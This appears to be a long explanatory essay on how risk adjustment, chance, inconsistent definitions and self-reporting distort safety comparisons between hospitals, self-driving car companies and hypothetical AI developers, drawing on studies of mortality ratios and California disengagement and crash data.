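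David Shahian, a surgeon at Massachusetts General Hospital, and colleagues compared vendors' methods in *Variability in the measurement of hospital-wide mortality rates* (2010). One method classed 28 hospitals as having more deaths than expected in 2006, but 12 of them had fewer than expected by at least one other method. The methods also counted different patients. They covered between 28% and 95% of discharges, and two of them selected patients with death rates of 4.0% and 5.9%, when the state average was 2.1%. For individual patients, the risks predicted by any two methods had a correlation of only 0.46 to 0.70, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

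The researchers could not say which of the four methods was best, because nobody had an objective measure of hospital quality to test them against. According to Harvard Medical School, the researchers told the state they couldn't recommend any of the methods.

Adjusted death rates for English hospitals also depended on the method used. Black (2010), in *Assessing the quality of hospitals*, gives the example of Basildon and Thurrock Hospital, which had 32% more deaths than expected by one company's method and 7% more by another's. A systematic review, *What is the empirical evidence that hospitals with higher-risk adjusted mortality rates provide poorer quality care?*, recommends rerunning every comparison with several methods. It also repeats a sardonic suggestion that hospitals might do the same and publish only the most favourable result.

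An analyst can rerun the comparison with different strata, a different reference group, and different rules for excluding sessions. If the difference between A and B stays in the same direction each time, the choice of method probably isn't responsible for it. But every version could share a fault, particularly if they all rely on the developers' own records of who did what.

### The constant risk fallacy

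Adjustment assumes that a recorded risk factor has the same relationship to risk everywhere. In 2007, Nicholl called this assumption the "constant risk fallacy" and pointed out that when it is false, adjusting can make a comparison worse than using the crude figures.

*Evidence of methodological bias in hospital standardised mortality ratios* (Mohammed, Deeks and colleagues, 2009) gives a worked example. Two hospitals each admit 7,000 patients, equally ill and equally well treated, and 1,500 die at each. The first hospital records all its patients' other illnesses, and the adjustment formula predicts 1,500 deaths. The second often leaves those illnesses out of the notes, so its patients look healthier than they are and the formula predicts only 743. After adjustment, the second hospital seems to have twice as many deaths as it should, even though the crude comparison was fair.

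The same thing could happen to B if its software logged a quarter of its agent sessions as chats because those agents work inside a chat window. B would then appear to have handled 40 million chats and 60 million agent sessions. At the pooled reference rates, its expected incidents would drop from 2,525 to 1,939, and its observed-to-expected ratio would rise from 0.96 to 1.25. B would look slightly worse than A, whose ratio is 1.22, even though B's agents had behaved no differently.

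The same category can also carry different risks in different places, even when everyone records it correctly. Some English hospitals admitted many people with minor complaints through their emergency departments, partly to meet targets on waiting times. Emergency admissions at those hospitals were less dangerous than elsewhere, but the formula treated them as equally dangerous, which made the hospitals' results look better than they were. An AI company that used agents for trivial requests, such as checking the weather, would similarly look safer than it was if the formula treated every agent session as risky.

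Mohammed and colleagues looked for such problems at four hospitals in the English West Midlands. They tested for interactions, meaning cases where a risk factor had a different effect on deaths at a particular hospital than the national formula assumed. They found none for sex or deprivation and only a tiny one for age. Emergency admission had a large interaction, raising the odds of death by 38% to 355% more than the formula allowed, depending on the hospital and year. The index of patients' other illnesses also had an interaction in the first two years, but it faded as the hospitals recorded diagnoses more fully, which suggests that uneven recording had caused it.

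However, the test can't identify the cause of an interaction. In the example of A and B, agent work multiplies the incident rate by 20 at A and by 30 at B. The two companies may label sessions differently, or B may be unusually good at chats, in which case the adjusted figures correctly reflect that. An analyst would have to read transcripts to find out. The test might also miss the interaction, because B had only 20 chat incidents, and chance alone would produce a discrepancy this large about 9% of the time.

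Mohammed and colleagues suggest a simpler way to spot dangerous variables, by asking whether the recorded value would change if the same patient had gone to a different hospital. Age wouldn't change, so it passes, but emergency admission might. Few of the facts AI developers record about a session pass this test. Even age often fails, because developers have to guess it.

Aylin, Bottle and Jarman, the team behind the English ratios, replied in *Monitoring mortality* (2009) that the size of the distortion matters more than its existence, and called the example of the two hospitals extreme and artificial. Real effects can be modest. *Did hospital mortality in England change from 2005 to 2010?* cites a finding that leaving out patients' other illnesses altogether moved the ratio by more than 5 points, on a scale where 100 is average, at only 16% of hospital trusts. This is a good answer for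 other illnesses, but emergency admission had much larger interactions.

### Whether deaths measure the quality of a hospital

Even a perfectly adjusted outcome may not reflect how well a hospital did its job. *Using hospital mortality rates to judge hospital performance* (Lilford and Pronovost, 2010) argues that hospital deaths mostly don't. About 5% of patients die in hospital, and a Harvard study found that 0.25% of admissions ended in an avoidable death, so only about one death in 20 is preventable. If a hospital's preventable deaths doubled, its total deaths would rise by just 5%, which would be hard to see when adjusted death rates vary by about 60% across British hospitals.

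A later study, *Avoidability of hospital deaths and association with hospital-wide mortality ratios* (Hogan, Zipfel and colleagues, 2015), found little relation between a hospital trust's mortality ratio and its share of avoidable deaths. Doctors reviewed 100 deaths at each of 34 English trusts and judged 3.6% of them probably avoidable. Where a trust's ratio was 10 points higher, the avoidable share was only 0.3 percentage points higher, and the data were also compatible with no relation at all. The doctors' judgments were not very reliable, since pairs of reviewers agreed at 0.45 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

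Defenders of the ratios say they are only a screening tool. *Strengths and weaknesses of hospital standardised mortality ratios* (Bottle, Jarman and Aylin, 2011) gives the example of Mid Staffordshire, a hospital trust with 27% more deaths than expected in 2005–06. Its managers spent much of their effort checking whether poor record-keeping explained the figure. The regulator's ratings relied largely on self-assessment, and it rated the trust "good" for quality in 2007–08. It then investigated and found that poor care had led to unnecessary deaths.

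Lilford and Pronovost argue that investigators might have found equally bad care at other hospitals if they had looked as hard, and that a public investigation is itself a punishment. They don't claim that Mid Staffordshire was blameless. We can't tell from one success how often a high ratio leads investigators to a bad hospital, but the managers at Mid Staffordshire would have done better to look at the wards than at the coding. A high adjusted rate seems a good reason for someone to read an AI company's transcripts, but not to fine it.

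The objection about preventable deaths is weaker for many AI incidents than for hospitals. Most patients who die would have died anyway, whereas an agent that breaks into a stranger's server has clearly done something wrong. But the objection applies fully to harms with many causes. If an analyst counted suicides among chatbot users, most of the deaths would have happened without the chatbot, and differences between companies would mainly reflect who their users were.

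### Why heart surgery is easier to compare

Critics and defenders agree more than the titles of their papers suggest. Lilford and Pronovost accept the use of death rates for heart surgery and other procedures that depend heavily on technical skill. Black wants to replace hospital-wide ratios with national clinical audits, in which specialists collect detailed data on one condition at a time. Shahian, Iezzoni and Meyer (2012) would limit the measure to conditions where the link between deaths and quality is clear and the samples are large enough.

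Data quality can affect a comparison even when it covers only one type of operation. In *Comparison of clinical and administrative data sources*, Shahian, Silverstein and colleagues (2007) compared two counts of bypass operations in Massachusetts in 2003. The state's audited clinical registry had 4,440 operations with a death rate of 2.05%, and its administrative database had 5,657 with a death rate of 2.88%. The database had wrongly included many operations that combined a bypass with another procedure. One hospital looked abnormal only in the administrative data.

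But even with a good registry, some pairs of hospitals can't be compared reliably. Shahian and Normand (2008), in *Comparison of "risk-adjusted" hospital outcomes*, examined 14 Massachusetts hospitals and found that each one's patients overlapped enough with those of all the others combined to allow a comparison, but that some pairs of hospitals didn't overlap enough. If one hospital takes frail patients and another takes fit ones, comparing them means using a formula to guess how each would do with the other's patients.

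AI usage data currently meet only a few of the conditions that make heart surgery comparable.

| Condition | AI usage data in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Large numbers of cases | Met for ordinary use, but severe incidents are rare |
| The same categories everywhere | Partly met for work tasks, which OpenAI and Anthropic both sort by O*NET |
| The same method of recording | Not met, because each company uses its own classifier |
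| Complete coverage | Not met; the ChatGPT figures leave out enterprise accounts and the Codex coding agent |
| One definition of the outcome | Not met |
| Overlapping cases | Likely for everyday chat and coding, but outsiders can't check it for risky agent work |

Developers could fairly easily improve how they record the differences in use that they adjust for. *Index Blood Tests and National Early Warning Scores* describes a formula that predicts deaths from patients' blood results and vital signs. Two hospitals will normally get the same blood result for a patient, even though they may diagnose the patient differently. Similarly, a log entry showing that an AI agent had permission to delete files should vary less between developers than a language model's rating of the session as "high autonomy", so it would be safer to adjust for the permissions.

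### How large a hidden difference would erase the gap

An analyst can't adjust for a risk factor that nobody recorded, but can work out how strong it would have to be to change the result. In 1959, Jerome Cornfield and colleagues used this reasoning to argue against the idea that some hidden trait explained why smokers got more lung cancer.

After standardisation, A has 19.1 incidents per million sessions and B has 14.05, so A's rate is 1.36 times B's. Suppose some sessions give the model access to especially sensitive systems, such as a company's live customer database, and that this multiplies the chance of an incident by *R*, in chats and agent sessions alike. If *a* is the share of such sessions at A and *b* the share at B, then two equally safe developers would have rates in the ratio:

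(1 + *a*(*R* − 1)) / (1 + *b*(*R* − 1))

The hidden factor explains the whole gap when this equals 1.36. If 10% of B's sessions have sensitive access, A would need the following shares:

| Sensitive access multiplies risk by | Share of A's sessions needed to erase the gap |
|---|---|
| 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 32% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 10 | 18% |

The first row is hard to believe, since A's users would have to be five times as likely as B's to give the model sensitive access. The third row is quite plausible. Agent sessions are already 20 or 30 times as risky as chats, so it would not be surprising if some kinds of agent session were 5 times as risky as others, and the share with sensitive access might easily be 23% for A and 10% for B. B's advantage is therefore uncertain until someone finds out what the agents had access to.

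Whatever share B has, the factor must either multiply the risk by at least 2.06 or be at least 2.06 times as common at A as at B. Epidemiologists call this threshold the E-value. Such a factor would be much less likely to explain a larger gap. If A's adjusted rate were four times B's, the threshold would be about 7.5, and it is hard to think of a factor that strong that an analyst would have overlooked.

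### How far chance can move a count

The simplest model of luck is the Poisson distribution, which applies when incidents occur independently and at a steady average rate. If a developer averages λ incidents a year, the probability of exactly *n* in a given year is:

e^(−λ) λ^*n* / *n*!

The standard deviation of the incident count is √λ, where λ is the average count. A developer that averages 100 incidents will usually have between 80 and 120, while one that averages 4 will usually have between 0 and 8.

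The analyst has to infer the average from the count. A count of 4, such as the four break-ins that Anthropic found in its own tests, is compatible with an underlying average anywhere from 1.1 to 10.2. This range is a 95% interval. If the average were 1.1, four or more incidents would occur only 2.5% of the time, and if it were 10.2, four or fewer would be just as rare. A rival with 8 incidents and the same exposure might well be equally safe.

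Incidents often come in clumps, which makes their count more uncertain. Suppose 400 incidents came from 20 faulty configurations that each caused 20. The Poisson formula gives a standard deviation of 20 for a count of 400, but it assumes the incidents are independent. Here chance affects the number of faulty configurations, so the standard deviation is about 89 (20 × √20). The analyst should count independent causes when measuring uncertainty, even if the published rate counts every harmful action.

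A count of zero also has a confidence interval. If a developer has had no incidents in *n* sessions, the upper 95% limit on its rate is about 3/*n*. This "rule of three" follows from setting the probability of no incidents, e^(−λ), to 5%, which gives an expected count, λ, of 3.0. A start-up with no incidents in 50,000 agent sessions can rule out rates above 60 per million, so it can't yet conclude that its agents are safer than A's, which have a rate of 40 per million. It would need 75,000 sessions without an incident to conclude that, and 100,000 to conclude that its agents are safer than B's.

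A count of zero is more informative when exposure is much larger. OpenAI's monitor raised no alerts of the highest severity in tens of millions of internal coding runs. If there were 20 million runs, the upper limit on the rate of such alerts is 0.15 per million. How well that limit applies to actual incidents depends on how reliably the monitor detects them.

### 275 million miles without a death

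The best-known use of this arithmetic is in *Driving to Safety*, where Kalra and Paddock asked how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they were at least as safe as human drivers. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports the answer as 275 million miles without a death, for 95% confidence. This follows from the rule of three, since Americans have about 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven, and 3 divided by that rate is about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need more than 12 years to cover that distance.

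The test is also very hard to pass. A car exactly as safe as a human driver would have a 95% chance of killing someone before finishing it. One death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock found that some comparisons would take hundreds of billions of miles, and concluded that test driving alone can't demonstrate safety before the cars go on sale. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) points out that, as a result, nobody may be able to measure the safety of these cars accurately until a great many are on the road.

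AI agents accumulate exposure much faster than cars. If the worst acceptable rate of some severe accident is 1 per 10 million sessions, a developer needs 30 million sessions without one as evidence that its rate is lower, and B handles 80 million agent sessions in a single period. But developers replace their models every few months. Sessions with the old model are evidence about the new one only if the change had little effect on safety, which is often uncertain.

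### How many incidents a comparison needs

Comparing two developers takes more data than testing one against a fixed standard, because both counts vary. Analysts usually plan for 5% significance, meaning a 5% chance of declaring a difference when there is none, and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the size they care about. With equal exposure, if one developer's true rate is *R* times the other's, the safer developer needs roughly this many incidents:

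7.85 × (1 + 1/*R*) / (ln *R*)²

The 7.85 comes from the chosen significance and power.

| True ratio of rates | Incidents at the safer developer | Incidents at the other |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 26 |
| 2 | 25 | 49 |
| 1.33 | 166 | 221 |
| 1.1 | 1,650 | 1,815 |

Distinguishing even a doubled rate from chance takes about 25 incidents at one developer and 49 at the other. Most developers have far fewer publicly known severe incidents than that. The third row shows the gap between A's and B's agents, which have 40 and 30 incidents per million sessions. Detecting that gap would take about 5.5 million agent sessions from each developer.

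The difference between A's and B's standardised rates is 5.05 per million, with a 95% interval from 3.2 to 6.9, so luck is a very poor explanation for it. If each had handled 1 million sessions instead of 100 million, the interval would run from about −14 to 24, which is too wide to show which developer has the lower rate. But even a narrow interval accounts only for luck, so a hidden difference in the users' work could still explain all of B's advantage.

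### Funnel plots

The funnel plot, popularised by the statistician David Spiegelhalter, shows many institutions at once without ranking them. Each institution is a point, with its expected number of events on the horizontal axis and its ratio of observed to expected events on the vertical axis. Two curves show how far an average institution's ratio could stray from 1 by chance. They form a funnel because the ratio strays less for institutions with more expected events. The usual outer limits contain 99.8% of average institutions and lie at about 1 ± 3.09/√*E*, where *E* is the expected number of events.

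A's expected count is 475 incidents, so its limits are 0.86 and 1.14, and its ratio of 1.22 falls outside them. B's ratio of 0.96 falls inside its limits of 0.94 and 1.06. These limits are rough because the reference group has only two developers. A small company with 3 incidents where 1 was expected has a much higher ratio than A, but an average company with the same expected count would have 3 or more incidents one time in 12, so the small company's point stays inside the funnel.

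The strict limits help when there are many points. If all 149 English trusts were average, we would expect seven or eight to fall outside 95% limits by luck alone, but fewer than one to fall outside 99.8% limits. Bottle and colleagues report that 59 fell outside the 99.8% limits in 2008–09. Luck can't explain this, and the plot can't show whether the cause was differences in care or differences in patients that the formula missed.

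Spiegelhalter widened the limits to allow for imperfect adjustment. REF's *Methods for Comparing Clinical Outcomes across Institutions*, written for a national assessment of British university research, explains that the funnel's sides then become nearly parallel at high volumes. Suppose unrecorded differences between AI developers' users typically shift a ratio by 15% either way. A's limits then widen to 0.52 and 1.48, and its ratio of 1.22 falls within them. The 15% is hard to estimate from so few developers.

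### Shrinkage and ranks

Multilevel models pull estimates towards the average, and this shrinkage can change which organisations look abnormal. Using data on the same Massachusetts bypass patients, Shahian and colleagues found one outlier hospital with ordinary regression and none with a multilevel model.

The amount of shrinkage depends on how much the analyst assumes developers really differ. Adding 20 to both a developer's observed and expected incidents amounts to assuming that true ratios have a standard deviation of about 0.22, because 1/√20 is 0.22. An analyst who thought developers varied more, with a standard deviation of 0.5, would add only 4. The small company with 3 incidents where 1 was expected would then have a ratio of 1.40 instead of 1.10. It makes sense to publish the raw count beside the shrunken ratio so readers can see how much of the result comes from the assumption.

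Ranks are less stable than the rates behind them. Marshall and Spiegelhalter studied 52 British fertility clinics in *Reliability of league tables of in vitro fertilisation clinics*. The clinics' live birth rates differed substantially, and by more than chance could explain, but their ranks were still very uncertain. Marshall and Spiegelhalter warn that small institutions are especially likely to get undeserved credit or blame.

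A developer's rank is unstable because it depends on other developers' luck as well as its own, and because a tiny change in its rate can move it past several others. Imagine six developers with true rates of 20, 21, 22, 23, 24 and 25 incidents per million sessions, each with 4 million sessions. The best would have 80 incidents on average and the next best 84, but more than a third of the time the second would have fewer incidents than the first. A table of rates with intervals would show that the six developers are similar, while a ranking would hide this by listing them from best to worst.

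### Frequent minor events as a stand-in for severe ones

Severe incidents are usually too rare to compare, so an analyst may want to compare minor ones instead. Suppose one developer's agents make 400 small unauthorised changes to customers' files in a year, and a rival's make 200 with the same exposure. Chance can't explain that gap. If 1 in 100 such changes leads to serious damage at either company, the first should expect 4 serious accidents a year and the second 2. Detecting that difference from serious accidents alone would take about 12 years.

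The shortcut works only if the same share of minor events turns serious at both companies. Perhaps the first developer lets its agents make small changes freely but requires confirmation before anything irreversible. If only 1 in 500 of its minor events turns serious as a result, it should expect 0.8 serious accidents a year against its rival's 2, and the ranking by minor events is backwards. There is reason to expect such differences, because Lilford and Pronovost report little or no correlation between how well a hospital does on one standard of safe care and how well it does on another.

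Some minor events are better stand-ins for serious accidents than others. An agent that gets past an access control and reaches a stranger's database is a better one than an agent that misnames a file, because it has taken nearly every step of a serious accident, even if it happens to change nothing. Lilford and Pronovost would go further and measure practice directly, by auditing how often staff follow the steps known to keep patients safe. For agents, this could mean measuring the share of irreversible actions for which the agent first obtained permission. A developer would then have thousands of observations and know what to fix, though Lilford and Pronovost caution that such audits are biased if different observers review different organisations.

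Unequal detection also distorts counts of minor events more than counts of severe ones, so switching from severe events to minor ones reduces noise but increases bias. The switch is usually worthwhile when a company compares its agents with last year's, provided that its monitoring and safeguards have stayed the same. When two companies use different monitors, the larger counts may only make a misleading difference between them look certain.

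## What self-driving car reports show about comparing companies

From 2014, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) required every company testing self-driving cars on public roads to report its miles and its disengagements, the moments when the driver or the system switched off a test car's automation. Disengagements were frequent and minor, and companies recorded them differently. Journalists divided miles by disengagements and ranked the companies. By 2020 even the company at the top of the ranking was calling such comparisons unhelpful, and in April 2026 California adopted rules that dropped the measure.

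### What counted as a disengagement

The rule, *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* in the California Code of Regulations, covered disengagements that happened because the technology detected a failure or because safety required the test driver to take immediate control. Each company sent the DMV an annual report with the causes, the types of road, who or what initiated the disengagements, and each car's monthly mileage.

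Whether safety required the driver to take over is a matter of judgment, and the rule set no threshold for speed, distance or braking force. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, which explains the 2026 changes, describes the old rule more broadly than its text, as covering any deactivation, including precautionary and routine ones. Twenty companies filed reports for 2017, and eight of them, including Waymo and Baidu, had to resubmit because they had explained too little, according to TechNode's *Baidu's autonomous cars disengage* (2018).

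Apple narrowed its definition of a reportable disengagement partway through a single reporting year. Until June 2018 it reported every manual takeover and every software disengagement. From July it reported only "important" ones, which its filing, as quoted by Consumer Watchdog, described as those that might have led to a safety-related event or a traffic violation. AppleInsider's *Apple's self-driving vehicles disengage frequently by design, reveals letter to DMV* gives the counts.

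| Period | Autonomous miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2017 to June 2018 | 24,604 | 76,557 | 0.3 |
| From July 2018 | 56,135 | 28 | 2,005 |

The reported rate improved about 6,000-fold. Apple's cars may have got better that summer, but nearly all of this must be the new definition.

The rankings used a figure of one disengagement every 1.1 miles for Apple. It covered the year to November 2018, but almost all of the disengagements came from before July and about 70% of the miles came from after, so it didn't reflect Apple's rate in either period. Based on this figure, The Robot Report called Apple's performance amateurish. MacRumors' *Apple's Self-Driving Car Performance May Not Be So Bad After All* (2019) pointed out that Apple would rank much better if other companies were using a threshold like its new one, but nobody outside those companies knew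 whether they were.

The following year, Apple had 64 disengagements in 7,544 miles, according to VentureBeat's *California DMV releases latest batch of autonomous vehicle disengagement reports*. That is one every 118 miles, 17 times the rate it had reported since July 2018. Apple might have moved to harder roads, changed its threshold again, or tested worse software, but the totals don't show which.

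### Baidu above Waymo

Baidu ranked ahead of Waymo in California in 2019 by miles driven per disengagement. TechNode's *Baidu tops California's new self-driving report* (2020) reports that Baidu's four cars had six disengagements in 108,300 miles, or one every 18,050 miles. Waymo's 153 cars drove 1.45 million miles, with one disengagement every 13,219 miles. The Robot Report's *Self-driving vehicles drove nearly 2.9M test miles in California* lists Cruise third, at 12,221 miles per disengagement, and AutoX fourth, at 10,685.

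Baidu ranked first with only six disengagements in 108,300 miles. At Waymo's rate, a company would average about eight over that distance, and would have six or fewer nearly 30% of the time. Three more disengagements would have dropped Baidu to third. The 95% interval for a count of six runs from 2.2 to 13.1, so Baidu's underlying figure could have been from about 8,300 to 49,000 miles per disengagement.

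Baidu's improvement over time is also hard to interpret. Its cars disengaged once every 41 miles in its 2017 report, once every 206 miles in 2018, and once every 18,050 miles in 2019. Baidu attributed the last change, an 88-fold improvement in a year, to a rapid expansion of its testing. More testing could well have improved the software, but it could also have added miles that were easier to drive.

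Waymo publicized the measure when it was ahead, announcing in February 2019 that its rate had halved, to one disengagement every 11,017 miles (Waymo, 2019). A year later, after Baidu overtook it, Waymo said that the metric did not "distinguish its performance from others in the self-driving space" (Claims Journal, 2020). Kyle Vogt, Cruise's chief technology officer, called it a myth that disengagements meaningfully signal whether a car is ready for commercial use, although Cruise's own miles per disengagement had just risen by 134%.

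Waymo's objection served its own interests, but it could still be right. Baidu had the most to gain from the ranking, and it agreed that comparing companies this way was "not that meaningful", according to LINE Today. It thought the data were better suited to tracking one company over time. Apple's figures show that this works only while the company uses the same definition and the same roads.

A DMV spokesman also warned in February 2020 that the reports were not intended to compare one company with another, and the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026) repeats the warning. But the DMV kept publishing named companies' miles and disengagements together, so anyone could work out a ranking in a few minutes.

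### Easy roads, missing miles and reluctant drivers

Even if every company had defined disengagements the same way, miles per disengagement would have depended on where each company drove. Suppose a car needs its driver to take over once every 20,000 miles on highways and once every 2,000 miles on city streets. A company that drives 90% of its test miles on highways will report one disengagement about every 10,500 miles, but if it drives 90% of them in the city, it will report one about every 2,200 miles.

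Cruise did most of its testing in San Francisco, while Waymo's main test area in California was the Silicon Valley suburbs. Cruise's CEO, Kyle Vogt, said in 2017 that a minute of testing in the city was about as valuable as an hour in the suburbs. That claim favored his own company, and 60 to 1 is probably too high. But a much smaller difference would have reversed the order of Waymo and Cruise in 2019, when their disengagement rates were 8% apart.

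The reports left out much of the companies' driving, including tests in other states, on private roads and in simulation. Waymo, for example, did most of its driving in Phoenix, Arizona. A company could find its worst faults elsewhere and bring the corrected software to California. The reports also left out driving under a deployment permit, which lets a company offer its cars to the public, so a company's most mature service could be missing from the ranking while its experimental cars were counted.

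Companies also scored better on this measure if their drivers left the automation on. A company records a disengagement if a test driver takes over as the car drifts towards a cyclist, but not if the driver waits and the car corrects itself. A company could therefore improve its figure by telling its drivers to wait longer, which would make its testing more dangerous. According to a 2018 article on Consumer Watchdog's site, engineers sometimes switched off the automation on purpose to check their systems, so careful testing could make a company look worse.

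The figures may still have been somewhat informative at the extremes. Uber had the worst rate for 2018, one disengagement every 0.4 miles, and one of its test cars killed a pedestrian that March. But Apple had the second-worst rate, mainly because it had reported every disengagement for part of the year.

### What California requires now

The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced the adoption of new rules on 28 April 2026. They replace disengagement reports with measures that the DMV considers closer to safety. Companies testing cars must now report the following each month:

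| Report | What companies must count |
|---|---|
| System failures, in cars with a test driver | Times the driver took over because a malfunction kept the system from driving reliably |
| Immobilisations, in driverless cars | Times a car stopped in the road and needed a person to intervene |
| Hard braking | Slowing by at least 3 metres per second, at more than 5 metres per second squared, for at least half a second, where the speed limit is 35 mph or more |
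| Miles travelled | Miles in autonomous mode, separately for cars with and without a test driver |

These four duties begin 120 days after the rules take effect, which would be late August 2026 if the rules took effect on the day of adoption. Transport Topics' *California Advances New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* describes a December 2025 draft under which companies with deployment permits would report quarterly. The rules also let police officers issue notices to companies whose cars break traffic laws. The California DMV's *Modified Regulatory Text* (2026), a January draft, gives 1 July 2026 as the start date for these notices.

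The braking rule leaves companies much less discretion than the old definition did, because a car's sensors can measure whether it slowed by 3 metres per second. The rule on system failures leaves them more discretion, because a driver who takes over just to be careful no longer creates a reportable event, so someone at the company has to decide whether the car had malfunctioned. Apple made a similar decision when it chose which disengagements were important. The January draft closes one loophole by requiring companies to report a failure even if their simulations predict that it would have been harmless.

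Hard braking is sometimes the right response, as when a car stops sharply for a child. Companies must report what kind of object triggered the braking. The DMV narrowed the reporting rule to faster roads partly because it feared that counts of harmless braking would mislead the public.

### Crashes and the federal reporting order

Crashes are a better measure than disengagements because they are much closer to the harm people care about, and other drivers, passengers and the police can often confirm them. Since 2021, the Standing General Order from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving or advanced driver assistance. The current version dates from June 2025, and California's new rules keep its reporting requirements in force within the state even if the federal government withdraws the order.

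Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) explain in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* why these reports can't support a ranking on their own. The order doesn't provide a measure of exposure, such as miles driven. Some companies also learn about more of their crashes than others. A robotaxi operator that monitors its whole fleet will hear about a scraped bumper, while a carmaker whose customers own the cars may not. Several reports can describe the same crash, and early reports may contain unverified details.

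An analyst can remove duplicate reports and wait for corrections, but for most fleets the missing mileage data has to come from the operator.

### Waymo against human drivers

Waymo has published its mileage and used it to compare its cars with human drivers. In a 2024 study that Lin and colleagues discuss, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo examined 7.14 million miles driven without a human driver. Their follow-up, published in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025, covered 56.7 million such miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin, up to January 2025.

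For the follow-up, the Waymo researchers built a human benchmark from police-reported crashes and driving mileage in the same areas. They limited the benchmark to ordinary passenger vehicles on surface streets, since Waymo's driverless cars then did little freeway driving, and gave more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drove most. This is the same idea as calculating how many incidents to expect given a hospital's patients or a developer's tasks.

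They then compared 11 types of crash separately. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than expected from the benchmark, 82% fewer with cyclists, and 96% fewer with other vehicles at intersections. No crash type was significantly more common than expected. Waymo's cars also had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse, but these are rare, so the 95% interval was wide, from 39% to 99%.

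Waymo also publishes figures by city on its website, which show how much the place matters. The rates are injury crashes per million miles.

| City | Waymo | Human benchmark | Waymo's rate as a share of the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.58 | 2.04 | 28% |
| San Francisco | 0.88 | 7.91 | 11% |
| Los Angeles | 0.90 | 2.39 | 38% |
| Austin | 0.63 | 3.30 | 19% |
| All four | 0.74 | 3.97 | 19% |

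The human benchmark for injury crashes per mile is almost four times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix. A company whose cars halved the human rate in San Francisco would still have nearly twice as many injury crashes per mile as one whose cars merely matched human drivers in Phoenix. Waymo's cars, for example, crash more often per mile in San Francisco than in Phoenix, but compare much better with human drivers in San Francisco.

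The comparison also depends on which crashes are counted. Waymo's rate is 81% below the benchmark for crashes in which any vehicle's airbag went off, and 95% below for crashes in which the Waymo car's own airbag went off. Both figures may be correct, but the first includes more of the harm to people in other vehicles.

The main criticism is that Waymo supplies the data, chooses the methods and benefits from the result. Lin and colleagues describe this as a tension between access and independence, because the company that knows most about the fleet also has the strongest interest in the answer. The problem is less serious for the crash counts, which outsiders can compare with the federal reports, than for the miles, which they have had less opportunity to check. However, Waymo would have had to overstate its miles more than fivefold to create the whole gap in injury crashes, which is very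 hard to believe. Its choices about the benchmark could more plausibly have changed the result modestly.

The RAVE (Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation) checklist is meant to limit such choices in studies that compare past crashes of self-driving cars with a benchmark. It recommends that researchers use the same definition of a crash for both groups, count miles that match those crashes, and account for geography, road type and the conditions in which the system can operate. For example, if a company's cars stay off the road in heavy rain, the benchmark shouldn't include people driving in heavy rain.

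The checklist has an independence problem too, because three of its 15 authors also wrote Waymo's 7.14-million-mile study. But staff of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety and university researchers also helped write it, and anyone can use it to criticise Waymo. Readers can't use it to check whether the operator reported its miles honestly.

### Tesla's figures and the roads behind them

Tesla follows few of these recommendations in its best-known safety figures. For the third quarter of 2025, it reported one crash every 6.36 million miles with its Autopilot driver-assistance system in use and compared this with a US average of one every 702,000 miles. By that comparison, Autopilot seems to make driving about nine times safer.

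But drivers use Autopilot mostly on highways, which have fewer crashes per mile than city streets. Suppose human drivers have one crash per million miles on highways and three in cities. If the average driver does a third of their miles on highways, the average rate is 2.33 per million. Someone who does 95% of their miles on highways has a rate of 1.10, less than half the average, even without automation.

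Tesla counts only crashes severe enough to set off an airbag or another active restraint, while the US average also includes milder ones reported to the police. Teslas are also newer than the average American car. A human supervises Autopilot and can prevent a crash by taking over, so Tesla's figure measures the driver and the software together.

Tesla also publishes a rate for its cars without Autopilot, about one crash every million miles. Comparing Autopilot with this rate is fairer, because the cars and the definition of a crash are the same, but the roads still differ. Noah Goodall, a transport researcher in Virginia, adjusted earlier Tesla figures for road type and drivers' ages, and most of Autopilot's apparent advantage disappeared.

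Dividing Waymo's crash rate by Tesla's would be a mistake, even though both companies count crashes and miles. Waymo's figures cover cars with nobody at the wheel on city streets, while Tesla's mostly cover cars supervised by a driver on highways.

### Press reports against mandatory reports

Companies that test self-driving cars in California must report every collision to the DMV within ten days. Self-driving is therefore one of the few fields where researchers can check incident data drawn from press reports against a fuller record. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for the AI Incident Database.

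The two sources overlapped for 85 months, up to February 2025. The database recorded at most four self-driving incidents in any month, while the DMV recorded as many as 22 collisions. The monthly counts were only weakly correlated (0.123), and allowing for a delay in press coverage raised the correlation only to 0.199.

Abraham and colleagues then used each source separately to sort every month into one of six phases, such as "rapid expansion" or "rare and mitigated". The sources gave the same phase in 15.3% of months. Chance alone would have produced agreement in 9.7%, given how often each source used each phase. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance was achieved:

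kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here it is (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062, barely better than chance.

Part of this disagreement was unavoidable, because the database had no incidents in 46 of the 85 months and the DMV data never fell into the "no occurrence" phase. All 13 months of agreement therefore came from the other 39, a rate of one in three, which is better than 13 in 85 but still poor.

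The test tracked the whole industry over time and didn't rank companies, but it is still relevant to rankings. Reporters write more about famous companies and dramatic crashes, so press coverage probably misses a larger share of some companies' collisions than of others'.

Adding mileage records to the press data made it possible to calculate incidents per mile. From December 2020 to November 2024, the number of incidents in the database stayed flat, while incidents per million miles seemed to fall. Abraham and colleagues conclude that growing deployment explains the incident counts. That may be right, but the evidence that the rate fell is weak, because a decline this large would appear more than a quarter of the time if the true rate weren't changing.

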